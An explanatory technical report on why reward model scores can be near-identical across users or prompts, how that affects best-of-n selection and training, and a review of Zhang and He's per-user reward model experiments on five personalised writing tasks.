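# Near-identical reward model scores across users and prompts, and their effect on best-of-n selection

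## Reward models, best-of-n selection and three kinds of uninformative score

A reward model is a neural network trained on human feedback to score candidate answers to a prompt, with higher scores for answers that people are more likely to prefer. It is often used for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to the same prompt (the candidate pool), the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The selection therefore depends on the differences between the scores. For some users and some prompts, those differences are close to zero, and some reward models rank the answers identically for everyone.

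Suppose two journalists, Ana and Ben, both ask for a headline for an article about their city's new tram line, and the language model offers four candidates:

- A: "Harbour tram line opens on Monday"
- B: "Will the new tram get you to work on time?"
- C: "Tram-endous: the harbour line is here"
- D: "Harbour tram: the stops, the fares, the bill"

Ana likes plain headlines and would choose A, while Ben likes jokes and would choose C. A useful personal reward model would score A highest for her and C highest for him. The tables below use invented numbers to show three ways a reward model can fail to do this.

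The scores may barely differ for one user:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Ben | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Ben's row looks much the same on his other prompts. If the differences of 0.01 are noise, selection does little better for him than a random draw, while Ana gets the headline she wanted.

The scores may also barely differ on one prompt, whoever asks:

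| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Ben | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Tomorrow's request for a soup recipe may produce well-separated scores for both of them. Only the tram headlines defeat the model.

Or the candidates differ clearly, but every user gets the same ranking:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Ben | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

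Both journalists receive A, and Ben's favourite comes last. A check on the spread of the scores would not reveal this problem. Each of Ben's scores differs from Ana's by exactly 0.10, so the order is the same for both.

### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model usually computes a single numerical score from a language model's internal state at the last token of the answer (a token is a word or piece of a word). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), such models have from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

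Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on chatbot answers. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. In pairwise form, the data show which answer the participant preferred but not how strongly.

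The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to scores. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′ with scores r(x, y) and r(x, y′), it sets

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(winner's score − loser's score) over all the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences.

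Each pair changes the scores with a weight of 1 − σ(gap), which is one half when the two answers have equal scores and below 0.05 when the model already orders them correctly with a gap of 3. A single comparison therefore always pushes tied answers apart, but contradictory comparisons cancel out. If a share p of the choices favours y, the gap that minimises the loss is log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5.

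The alternative is regression on numerical labels. Each answer has its own label, such as a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4, and training minimises the squared difference between score and label. Both methods remain in use. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six open reward models of seven to eight billion parameters. Three were trained on pairwise preferences, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and three on ratings, including ArmoRM-Llama3-8B.

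Labels can be computed instead of collected from people. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) measured how reward models fail for individual users. They computed their labels with ROUGE, which measures the overlap in words and word sequences between a generated text and a reference text, in this case one the user had written. They trained their plain per-user model to predict these labels using squared error, with an added term that favours the right order among high-scoring answers. The model therefore learns to predict how closely an answer resembles the user's own text, which is a proxy for what the user would like to read.

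### The constant that comparisons leave open

Take a trained reward model and add some amount c(x) to every score it gives for prompt x. The amount may differ from prompt to prompt. For two answers to the same prompt,

(r(x, y) + c(x)) − (r(x, y′) + c(x)) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

Adding 5 to the scores of all four tram headlines doesn't change the gap between any two scores, so the predicted probability and the training loss also stay the same.

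Each prompt has its own such constant because preference data normally compare answers to the same prompt, such as two tram headlines, and never a tram headline with a soup recipe. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that comparisons determine the scores up to a single shared constant if they link all the items, directly or through other items. Comparisons within prompts don't link answers to different prompts, so they leave a separate constant for each prompt. A real reward model scores all the prompts with one neural network, and its shared weights produce some overall score level for each prompt, but the comparisons don't determine that level.

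*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's choices, which fixes the scale of the scores and leaves only an additive constant undetermined. (A model that also predicts the noise does not fix the scale, since multiplying the scores and the noise by the same factor gives the same probabilities.) Near-constant scores from a pairwise-trained model therefore predict that choices between the candidates in a pool would be close to even, whether the scores are all near 0.5 or all near 7.

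Regression does determine the constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error on one prompt's answers into the error in the differences between the answers and the squared distance between the average score and the average rating. They then trained otherwise matched models with and without the second part, five times each, and tested them on 1,123 new prompts. At the larger size, 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained without the second part ordered pairs of answers slightly better, at 76.1% correct against 75.3%. But when the researchers pooled the answers to all prompts and kept the top-scoring 30%, the models trained with it selected answers that raters had scored 0.118 points higher on the 0 to 4 scale.

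The overall level of a prompt's scores can carry information even when the training loss does not depend on it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately sampled answers to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt, yet the selected answers got worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest drop for a pairwise-trained model. The level is therefore useful for filtering a dataset but not for best-of-n selection, where all the candidates answer the same prompt. The result also points to a risk with regression, because a model can reduce its loss by learning which prompts tend to attract good answers while giving every candidate for a prompt the same score.

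### Selecting for everyone or for one person

Best-of-n selection samples n responses y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x and returns the yᵢ with the highest score r(x, yᵢ). The order of the lower-scoring responses doesn't affect the result, and if two responses tie for the highest score, an arbitrary rule has to choose between them.

Researchers measure how far a reward model's selections fall short of the best available by comparing it with an oracle selector, which picks the candidate that scores highest on the reference quality measure. If the measure is Ana's and Ben's own preferences, the oracle returns A to her and C to him. In Zhang and He's experiments, it returns the candidate with the highest ROUGE score from pools of up to 30. No reward model can beat the oracle on the same pool by the same measure. The choice of measure matters because the headline with the highest ROUGE score is the one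 that most resembles what the user wrote, and the user might prefer another.

A global reward model learns from the pooled feedback of all users. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, liken this to assuming a single user whose preferences match the population's average. They imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints the same 49% every time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log(0.51 / 0.49), about 0.04, so pooling can produce a near-tie even when every person has a firm preference.

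A per-user reward model is trained on only one person's data. Training a complete network for each person would take a lot of compute, so Zhang and He train an adapter for each user, a small set of extra weights on top of a shared model of 1.5 billion parameters. Other designs use one model for everyone and give it information about the user, but that information may have no effect on its scores, as in the third tram table.

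### How much feedback one person supplies

A shortage of data quickly limits per-user training. PRISM offers more data per person than many public datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. Participants rated up to four answers to their opening message and two answers at every later turn, using a slider that recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. This produced 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored answers, or about 46 per person. Those 46 were spread over roughly 18 messages, so a typical pool held two or three answers. The two answers at later turns came from the same language model, and they were more alike and received closer ratings than the answers to opening messages.

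The participants were paid and spent an average of 70 minutes on the task. Volunteers give far less feedback. A dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about two and a half each. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) filtered the Chatbot Arena and PRISM datasets for users and comparisons suited to personalisation. The median remaining user had 7 preference pairs in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM.

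Newer datasets collect more comparisons per annotator. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, present Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from five countries, and list many conversations per annotator among its design features. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) kept only English-language data from annotators with at least 50 usable pairs and sampled 200 of these annotators. Their median was 225 pairs, which is close to the best case and comes from selecting the most productive people.

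Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought 530 PRISM participants back two years later and collected another 67,821 judgements, about 128 per person. They also found that a language model fine-tuned on each participant's original ratings did only marginally better than one fine-tuned on everyone's. This is indirect evidence about reward models, because the experiment tested the model that writes the answers, but it suggests that a few dozen ratings from one person may add little.

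Some researchers avoid the shortage of labels by simulating users. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) builds artificial users by mixing ten existing reward models in different proportions, and has them score eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts. Zhang and He's computed labels also avoid the shortage, because software can score any number of sampled candidates. Both sets of results are for users with many more labels than most real people would ever provide.

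### Correlation, and the several meanings of "collapse"

Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of numbers move together. Near 1, high values in one set go with high values in the other, and near −1 they go with low values. Near 0, a straight line fitted to the pairs gives little help in predicting one number from the other.

For best-of-n selection, the relevant correlation is between the candidates' scores and their true quality. Within-prompt correlation first subtracts each prompt's average from both, which removes the constant c(x) and any credit for recognising easy prompts. If the correlation is negative within one prompt's pool, the ranking is inverted, and the model tends to give worse answers higher scores. Zhang and He call this "query-level reward hacking", although reward hacking usually refers to a system exploiting flaws in its reward during training,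 and an inverted ranking can arise without such exploitation.

"Collapse" has more meanings. In *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023), it means that a reward model produces the same spread of scores on every prompt, which is nearly the opposite of producing scores with no spread. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), "preference collapse" means that minority preferences almost disappear from a language model's output after it is trained against a reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses "distribution collapse" for a language model's loss of variety as it maximises reward. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found "posterior collapse" in a personalized reward model, which ignored the variable meant to represent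 the user and applied the same reward function to everyone. A plainer term for such a model is "user-blind".

Zhang and He define user-level collapse as a reward model's failure for a whole user, which they identify by a correlation below 0.1 between its scores and true quality. They describe the scores for such users as near-constant, but the correlation does not measure spread. Random scores that range widely would also count as collapse. Scores that all lie between 0.50 and 0.51 could still follow quality perfectly, and best-of-n selection would then always pick the best answer.

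## What best-of-n selection takes from a score

Best-of-n selection returns the highest-scoring answer in the candidate pool, however small its lead. Suppose a reward model for Ben, the journalist who likes jokes, gives the four tram headlines these scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.5008 | 0.5004 | 0.5016 | 0.5012 |

The scores span only 0.0012, but C, the pun Ben would choose himself, has the highest score, so best-of-n selection returns it.

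Multiplying the scores by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which response best-of-n selects. If r(x, y) > r(x, y′), then a·r(x, y) + b > a·r(x, y′) + b for every a > 0 and every b. Multiplying Ben's scores by 1,000 and subtracting 500 gives 0.8, 0.4, 1.6 and 1.2, and C still wins. The same holds for any strictly increasing function, even a different one for each prompt. Stretching near-constant scores after the model has produced them therefore can't improve the selection.

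Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this as a formula. They replace each score by its position u, the share of the language model's possible answers to that prompt that would score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at position u. All n candidates fall below position u with probability uⁿ, so the position of the best one has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the expected quality of the selected answer is

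V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The scores enter this formula only through their positions.

The size of a score matters if a system uses it to decide when to stop sampling. A rule such as "stop once an answer scores above 3" sets a different standard on each prompt, because training on comparisons leaves a constant in the scores undetermined for each prompt. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) therefore converts each score to its position u before applying a stopping rule. Selecting from a fixed number of candidates doesn't require this conversion.

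### A perfect ranker is optimal

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n selection. A perfectly accurate model here is one that orders every pair of answers to the prompt by true quality and ties two answers only if they are equally good. It therefore picks an answer as good as the oracle selector's from any pool, so no other reward model can achieve higher average quality. The proof holds for every n and every language model, whatever the size of the gaps between scores.

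The proposition covers only perfect rankers. For imperfect ones, the share of correctly ordered pairs can be a poor guide to selection, because best-of-n uses only the top-ranked response. For example, Ana likes plain headlines, and her true order is A, D, B, C. A model that ranks them A, C, B, D orders only three of the six pairs correctly, no better than chance, but still selects her favorite headline. A model that ranks them D, A, B, C orders five of the six pairs correctly but selects her second choice.

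### Ties and rounding

If all the scores are equal, the tie-breaking rule determines which candidate the user gets. A random choice gives them an answer of average quality for the pool, the same as without a reward model. Some software instead returns the first candidate in the list. The argmax function in NumPy, a numerical library for Python, does this when several values share the maximum.

When the language model samples all candidates independently, the first is on average as good as any other, so both rules give the same expected quality. The rules differ if the list has a meaningful order, for example if a developer puts a cautious, low-randomness answer first and more random ones after it. Picking the first candidate would then give Ben the cautious headline every time the scores tied, and it might look as if the reward model had scored it higher.

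A tie for the highest score does less harm if it involves only some of the candidates. Gui and colleagues show that breaking ties at random gives the average quality of the tied group. If C and D tie for first place, Ben gets his joke half the time. Coarse scoring scales make ties common. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports ties in 67% of pairwise comparisons.

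Rounding can also create ties between scores that differ. Many neural networks run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, to save memory and time. Seven of the bits store the fraction, so the format has 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. Between 0.5 and 1, the step is therefore 0.5/128 = 1/256, or about 0.0039. The next value above 0.5 is about 0.5039, so anything between 0.5 and about 0.5019, including all four of Ben's scores, rounds down to 0.5.

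| Format | Fraction bits | Step between 0.5 and 1 | Ben's scores after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0039 | All equal 0.5 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.00049 | A and D tie, C stays highest |
| float32 | 23 | 0.00000006 | All four remain distinct |

Adding a constant to every score is harmless only in exact arithmetic, because rounding can turn small gaps into ties. Between 4 and 8, bfloat16 values are 1/32, or about 0.03, apart. If a model's scores for a prompt all lie near 7, gaps of 0.01 can disappear, although bfloat16 would preserve the same gaps near 0.1. Applying an increasing function can also create ties. Some reward models end with the sigmoid σ, which keeps scores between 0 and 1. It turns 7 and 8 into 0.9991 and 0.9997, and bfloat16 rounds both to 1.

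Converting rounded scores to float32 doesn't restore the differences lost to rounding. The model has to compute the final score in float32 and keep it in that format until the comparison. Even then, rounding in the earlier layers can shift each score slightly, which adds noise.

### Noise that stays when the signal shrinks

Noise, meaning any part of the score unrelated to quality, can also easily distort small gaps. For instance, a reward model might score headlines with a colon slightly higher because of chance patterns in its training data.

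Let q be a candidate's true quality, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and let its score be

s = a·q + e,

where a is the strength of the signal and e is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The covariance of s and q is a, and the standard deviation of s is √(a² + 0.25). Their correlation is therefore

ρ = a / √(a² + 0.25).

The table shows the effect of weakening the signal while the noise stays the same. The last column gives the chance of ordering two random candidates correctly, which is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π if quality and noise are normally distributed.

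| Signal a | Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of scores | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 56% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 51% |

Only the signal shrinks here, while the noise stays the same size, so rescaling the score afterwards cannot restore the correlation. Multiplying the finished score by 0.1 would have shrunk both equally and left the correlation at 0.89.

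The spread of the scores is a poor warning sign. The spread falls by about half between the first and third rows, while the correlation falls by almost four fifths. The scores in the last row still vary considerably, but almost all of the variation is noise. Detecting this requires an independent measure of quality, such as the user's own ratings.

### From correlation to expected quality

Zhang and He derive an approximation that links the correlation to the quality of the selected answer. For one user, let true quality have mean μ and standard deviation σ, let the scores have mean m and standard deviation τ, and let ρ be the correlation between them. (This σ is not the sigmoid function.) The derivation has three steps.

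1. Assume that expected quality rises in a straight line with the score. The line is then

   E[quality | score s] = μ + ρ·(σ/τ)·(s − m).

   A candidate whose score is one standard deviation above the mean is expected to be ρ standard deviations above the mean in quality.

2. Apply the line to the selected candidate. Its score is the largest of n, so its expected quality is

   U(n) = μ + ρ·(σ/τ)·(E[largest score] − m).

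3. Write the expected largest score as m + τ·eₙ, where eₙ is the expected maximum of n independent draws after rescaling the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The τ cancels:

   U(n) = μ + ρ·σ·eₙ.

The spread of the scores cancels out because best-of-n selection depends only on their order. A model whose scores spread over 0.001 does as well as one whose scores spread over 10, provided the correlation is the same.

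Zhang and He then replace eₙ with c·√(ln n), where c is a constant, which gives

U(n) ≈ μ + ρ·σ·c·√(ln n).

The square root comes from an upper bound. Let M be the largest of n draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For any λ > 0, the exponential of λ·E[M] is at most the average of exp(λM), because the exponential curve bends upwards. That average is at most the sum of the n separate averages of exp(λX) over the draws X, which is at most n·exp(λ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

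E[M] ≤ (ln n)/λ + λ/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). The bound therefore corresponds to c = √2, about 1.41.

For pools of practical size, the exact values for a normal distribution are well below the bound:

| n | Expected maximum eₙ | Bound √(2 ln n) | c needed to match eₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.01 |
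| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 1.17 |

The bound is 62% too high at n = 4 and 28% too high at n = 30, and the constant c would have to rise from 0.87 to 1.11 between those two sizes. Zhang and He avoid part of the problem by fitting the product c·σ to the oracle selector's results. They take the close fit as a sign that their quality scores are almost normally distributed. For a normal distribution, the bound becomes exact as n grows without limit. But even a perfect normal distribution is far from that limit at n = 30, so the fit supports the general shape of the curve more than any particular value of c.

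Suppose Ana would rate the language model's headlines at 60 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Using the exact values of eₙ, the formula predicts these ratings for the headline she receives:

| Correlation ρ | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oracle) | 65.6 | 70.3 | 80.4 |
| 0.9 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 78.4 |
| 0.2 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

With ρ = 0.2, choosing from thirty candidates helps the user less than choosing from two does with ρ = 0.9. The model with ρ = 0.2 would need more than a hundred candidates to match that result. If the correlation is negative, adding candidates makes the result worse.

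A real selector's recovery is the share of the oracle's gain over random choice that it achieves. The selector gains ρ·σ·eₙ and the oracle gains σ·eₙ, so under these assumptions recovery equals the correlation ρ at every pool size. Zhang and He extend the formula to a population of users by adding the shares of users and prompts on which the reward model fails.

For a pool of answers to one prompt, ρ must be the within-prompt correlation and σ the within-prompt spread of quality. Zhang and He formally define the correlation over all of a user's prompts and answers, although they describe the values they plot as averages over prompts. If ρ is pooled across prompts, the formula can overstate the gain from selection.

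### Where the approximation fails

The formula relies on the straight line holding at the top of the score range, because most selected answers come from there. With 4 candidates, the winner comes from the top tenth of the score distribution 34% of the time. With 30 candidates, it comes from the top tenth 96% of the time and from the top hundredth 26% of the time. A correlation over all candidates is computed mostly from answers that selection would not return.

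Zhang and He expect the correlation to be weaker among high-scoring answers, where training examples are scarce and differences in quality are subtle. They give this as the reason even their better models fall short of the oracle. To check whether the relationship was linear, they grouped headline candidates by predicted score and plotted the average true quality of each group. The points lay close to a line, with small departures at the extremes.

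The formula can hold even if the correlation is weaker among the highest scores. The derivation requires only that expected quality rise in a straight line with score, although Zhang and He assume that the correlation is about the same in every part of the range. If scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution with ρ = 0.5, the correlation within the top tenth of scores is only about 0.23, because those scores differ so little. The line is still straight, so U(n) = μ + ρ·σ·eₙ is still exact. The formula fails when the line bends and the highest scores no longer come with the expected rise in quality.

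How the selected answer's quality changes as n grows depends on the errors in the scores, because an extremely high score can come from an excellent answer or from a large error. Gui and colleagues analyse the case where the score is true quality plus an independent error and quality has an upper limit. With normally distributed errors, huge errors are so rare that an extreme score is strong evidence of quality, and selection keeps improving with n towards the best possible answer. With Laplace errors, large errors are more common, and selection improves only up to a plateau. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student's t-distribution, the top scores eventually come almost entirely from errors, and the selected answer's expected quality falls back to the average. A higher correlation between score and quality softens this fall but doesn't prevent it.

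Best-of-n selection can do worse than random choice if the reward model's errors are largest for bad answers. Bad answers then get the most extreme scores, and a large pool is likely to contain one with a very high score. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, selection got worse as n grew, even though the model ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Normally distributed noise was enough to cause this decline.

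They found that such failures were uncommon on real answers. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 candidates per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the answers with the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six involved the same set of programming problems. With one of these models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three others, selection did worse than a random draw from the start. These were general reward models judging whether an answer was correct. A model trained on one person's data has far fewer examples of that person's favourite answers, so it could well make more frequent errors among the answers it scores highest.

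Coarse scores cause another departure, even when the line is straight. If a model gives each answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, the rescaled scores are −1 and 1, and their expected maximum is 1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ. This is 0.88 at n = 4 and never exceeds 1, because once the pool contains an answer with a score of 1, further candidates can only tie with it. For normally distributed scores, the expected maximum reaches 2.04 at n = 30. At that n, the two-valued model achieves less than half the gain of a finely graded one with the same correlation.

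### Training a language model on the same scores

Developers also use reward models to train language models, and there the size of the gaps matters. In policy-gradient training, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes answers with above-average scores more likely. In the simplest case, where every possible answer has its own adjustable weight, the expected score changes with the weight of answer y at the rate

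π(y)·(r(y) − average score),

where π(y) is the probability of the answer. Suppose that each of the four headlines has a probability of 0.25. With Ana's scores from the first table of the report (0.82, 0.41, 0.20 and 0.63), the rate for her favourite is 0.25 × 0.305, or about 0.076. With Ben's scores from this section, the rate for his favourite is 0.25 × 0.0006, or 0.00015, about 500 times smaller. Both models rank the right headline first, but at the same step size, training towards Ben's taste would barely begin.

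Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the answers that the language model produces for a prompt, which equals half the expected squared difference between the scores of two such answers. When the average reward variance V over the training prompts is low, raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to V^(−1/3). With everything else equal, a variance a thousand times lower makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the scores. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples.

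In the simplified setting with one weight per answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can also be arbitrarily slow. Training can be fast with a model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrong, if that model scores one very good answer far above all the others.

The researchers tested the idea by training the language model Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM standing in for human judgement. Five learned reward models correctly ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. The researchers built a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate. On a common scale, its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the learned models. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training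 on one learned model even worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores.

Across these runs, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. The correlation for accuracy on the language model's own answers was −0.28, which reflects the deliberate inclusion of a perfectly accurate but slow reward model. Accuracy mattered more with longer training, when the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could decline as the language model exploited their errors.

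Multiplying all scores by 10 would raise the reward variance a hundredfold, but Razin and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. When the variance is low, noise can dominate gradient estimates based on a few sampled answers, and multiplication amplifies the noise too. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the pattern. They suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between answers, or sampling more answers per prompt to improve the estimates.

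## One reward model per user, measured on five writing tasks

*PerSPL* (2026) describes a trade-off between a global reward model, which can draw on everyone's judgements, and a per-user reward model, which has to learn from one person's limited feedback. In a preprint of May 2026, Zhang and He measured both kinds of model on five writing tasks. By their formula, each kind achieves about a fifth of the oracle selector's gain on average. The per-user models did better on three tasks and the global model on the other two.

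### The tasks, the users and the candidates

Two of the tasks come from LaMP, a public benchmark for personalised language models. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) describes them as writing a news headline in the user's headline style (LaMP-4) and turning an abstract into a paper title in the user's academic style (LaMP-5). The other three tasks come from LongLaMP (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of longer texts built from abstracts of scholarly papers, Amazon product reviews and Reddit posts. The prompt for a review, for example, contains the product description, the user's star rating and the user's short summary. Both benchmarks pair every prompt with the text the user published, which serves as the reference.

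Zhang and He chose the users with the longest histories:

| Task | Users | Prompts per user | Distinct candidates per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines (LaMP-4) | 30 | 800 | 24.9 |
| Paper titles (LaMP-5) | 30 | 401 | 16.8 |
| Abstracts (LongLaMP) | 20 | 1,119 | 30.0 |
| Product reviews (LongLaMP) | 20 | 629 | 30.0 |
| Reddit posts (LongLaMP) | 20 | 356 | 29.2 |

The selected users are far from typical. In the version of LongLaMP that Zhang and He used, the average user has a history of 118 abstracts, 37 reviews or 43 posts, according to Kumar and colleagues. The selected reviewers have about 17 times as much material as the average reviewer. Zhang and He say that users with little data are outside the scope of their study.

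The language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 30 candidates for each prompt, at a high randomness setting. To personalise them, the researchers put three to five of the user's most similar past texts into the prompt. For headlines and titles, the model often wrote duplicates, which the researchers removed. An "n = 30" result for titles therefore usually describes a choice among about 17 different titles.

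The quality measure is the average of two ROUGE scores. ROUGE-1 measures how many of their words two texts share. ROUGE-L, as *Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (2026) defines it, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose Ana's headline was "Harbour tram line opens on Monday". The candidate "On Monday, harbour tram line opens" has the same six words, so its ROUGE-1 is 1. The longest shared series, "harbour tram line opens", has four of the six words, so its ROUGE-L is 0.67 and the average is 0.83. The candidate "Waterfront tramway starts running next week" is just as plain but scores 0 because it shares no words with Ana's headline.

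Zhang and He trained the reward models on 80% of each user's data and kept 20% for evaluation. Both kinds of reward model start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter language model and receive the same input, which consists of a short instruction, the prompt and one candidate. The input doesn't identify the user or include any past texts. A per-user model can therefore store the user's taste only in its adapter, and the global model has to infer the user from the topic.

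The two kinds of model also differ in ways unrelated to personalisation. The global model was trained with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each ROUGE label as a probability, while the plain per-user models were trained with squared error plus a ranking term. The global model also made fewer passes through its data, in larger batches. These differences may account for some of the gap between them.

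### Collapse rates and inversion rates

Zhang and He summarise the failures with two rates. The collapse rate α is the share of users for whom the correlation between score and ROUGE is below 0.1. Among the remaining users, the inversion rate β is the share of prompts on which the correlation within the candidate pool is negative. For these users they also report ρ₊, the mean correlation on prompts where it is positive, and ρ₋, the mean on prompts where it is negative.

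| Task | Reward model | α | β | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Slope | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | Global | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.222 | −0.214 | 0.017 | 8.8% |
| Headlines | Per-user | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.273 | −0.202 | 0.093 | 1.4% |
| Titles | Global | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.300 | −0.261 | 0.035 | 7.4% |
| Titles | Per-user | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.312 | −0.266 | 0.090 | 1.8% |
| Abstracts | Global | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.323 | −0.254 | 0.110 | 0.4% |
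| Abstracts | Per-user | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.496 | −0.295 | 0.363 | 1.6% |
| Posts | Global | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.634 | −0.358 | 0.380 | 4.0% |
| Posts | Per-user | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.453 | −0.304 | 0.224 | 1.6% |
| Reviews | Global | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.486 | −0.122 | 0.462 | 1.3% |
| Reviews | Per-user | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.324 | −0.254 | 0.162 | 6.9% |

(The slope is the share of the oracle's gain that the formula in the next part predicts, and the last column compares that prediction with the results.)

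On product reviews, scores collapsed for 25% of users with their own reward models and for none with the global model. On titles, the global model's scores were inverted for 46% of the prompts, so it did no better than random choice.

Zhang and He describe the global model as stable, with low α and low β, because it averages over many users. That description fits the results on reviews but not on headlines, where a third of users fall below the threshold under the global model and a fifth under the per-user models. The global model also collapses for more users than the per-user models do on titles, and its inversion rate is higher on every task except reviews. Averaged over the five tasks, the global model has an α of 0.11 and a β of 0.31, and the per-user models have an α of 0.15 and a β of 0.25.

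All these collapse rates come from very few users. The 25% on reviews is five users out of 20, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 9% to 49%. (A breakdown by type of user elsewhere in the paper implies four users rather than five.) If five users collapse under one model and none under the other, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.06. Zhang and He repeated each experiment ten times and found standard deviations below 0.007 ROUGE, but the repetitions drew new candidates from stored pools, so these deviations don't measure how much the result would change with other users.

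Chance also inflates the inversion rate. If a model's scores had nothing to do with quality, about half of all prompts would show a negative correlation. With 17 candidates, the correlation measured on one prompt has a standard error of about 0.25, so a model with a true correlation of 0.1 on every title prompt would appear to invert about a third of them. But chance alone doesn't explain the result, because the inverted title prompts average −0.26 under the global model, and they would average about −0.20 if scores and quality were unrelated. Some title prompts probably do have a true inverted ranking, but 46% overestimates their share.

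### What counts as a collapsed user

Zhang and He also plot the scores of some collapsed users, and these cluster around a single value. A low correlation alone wouldn't show that scores are near-constant. In their example from product reviews, the correlation is −0.31. It would be undefined if the scores were exactly constant, because their standard deviation would be zero. The small differences between scores in that example did carry information about quality, but higher scores tended to go with lower quality.

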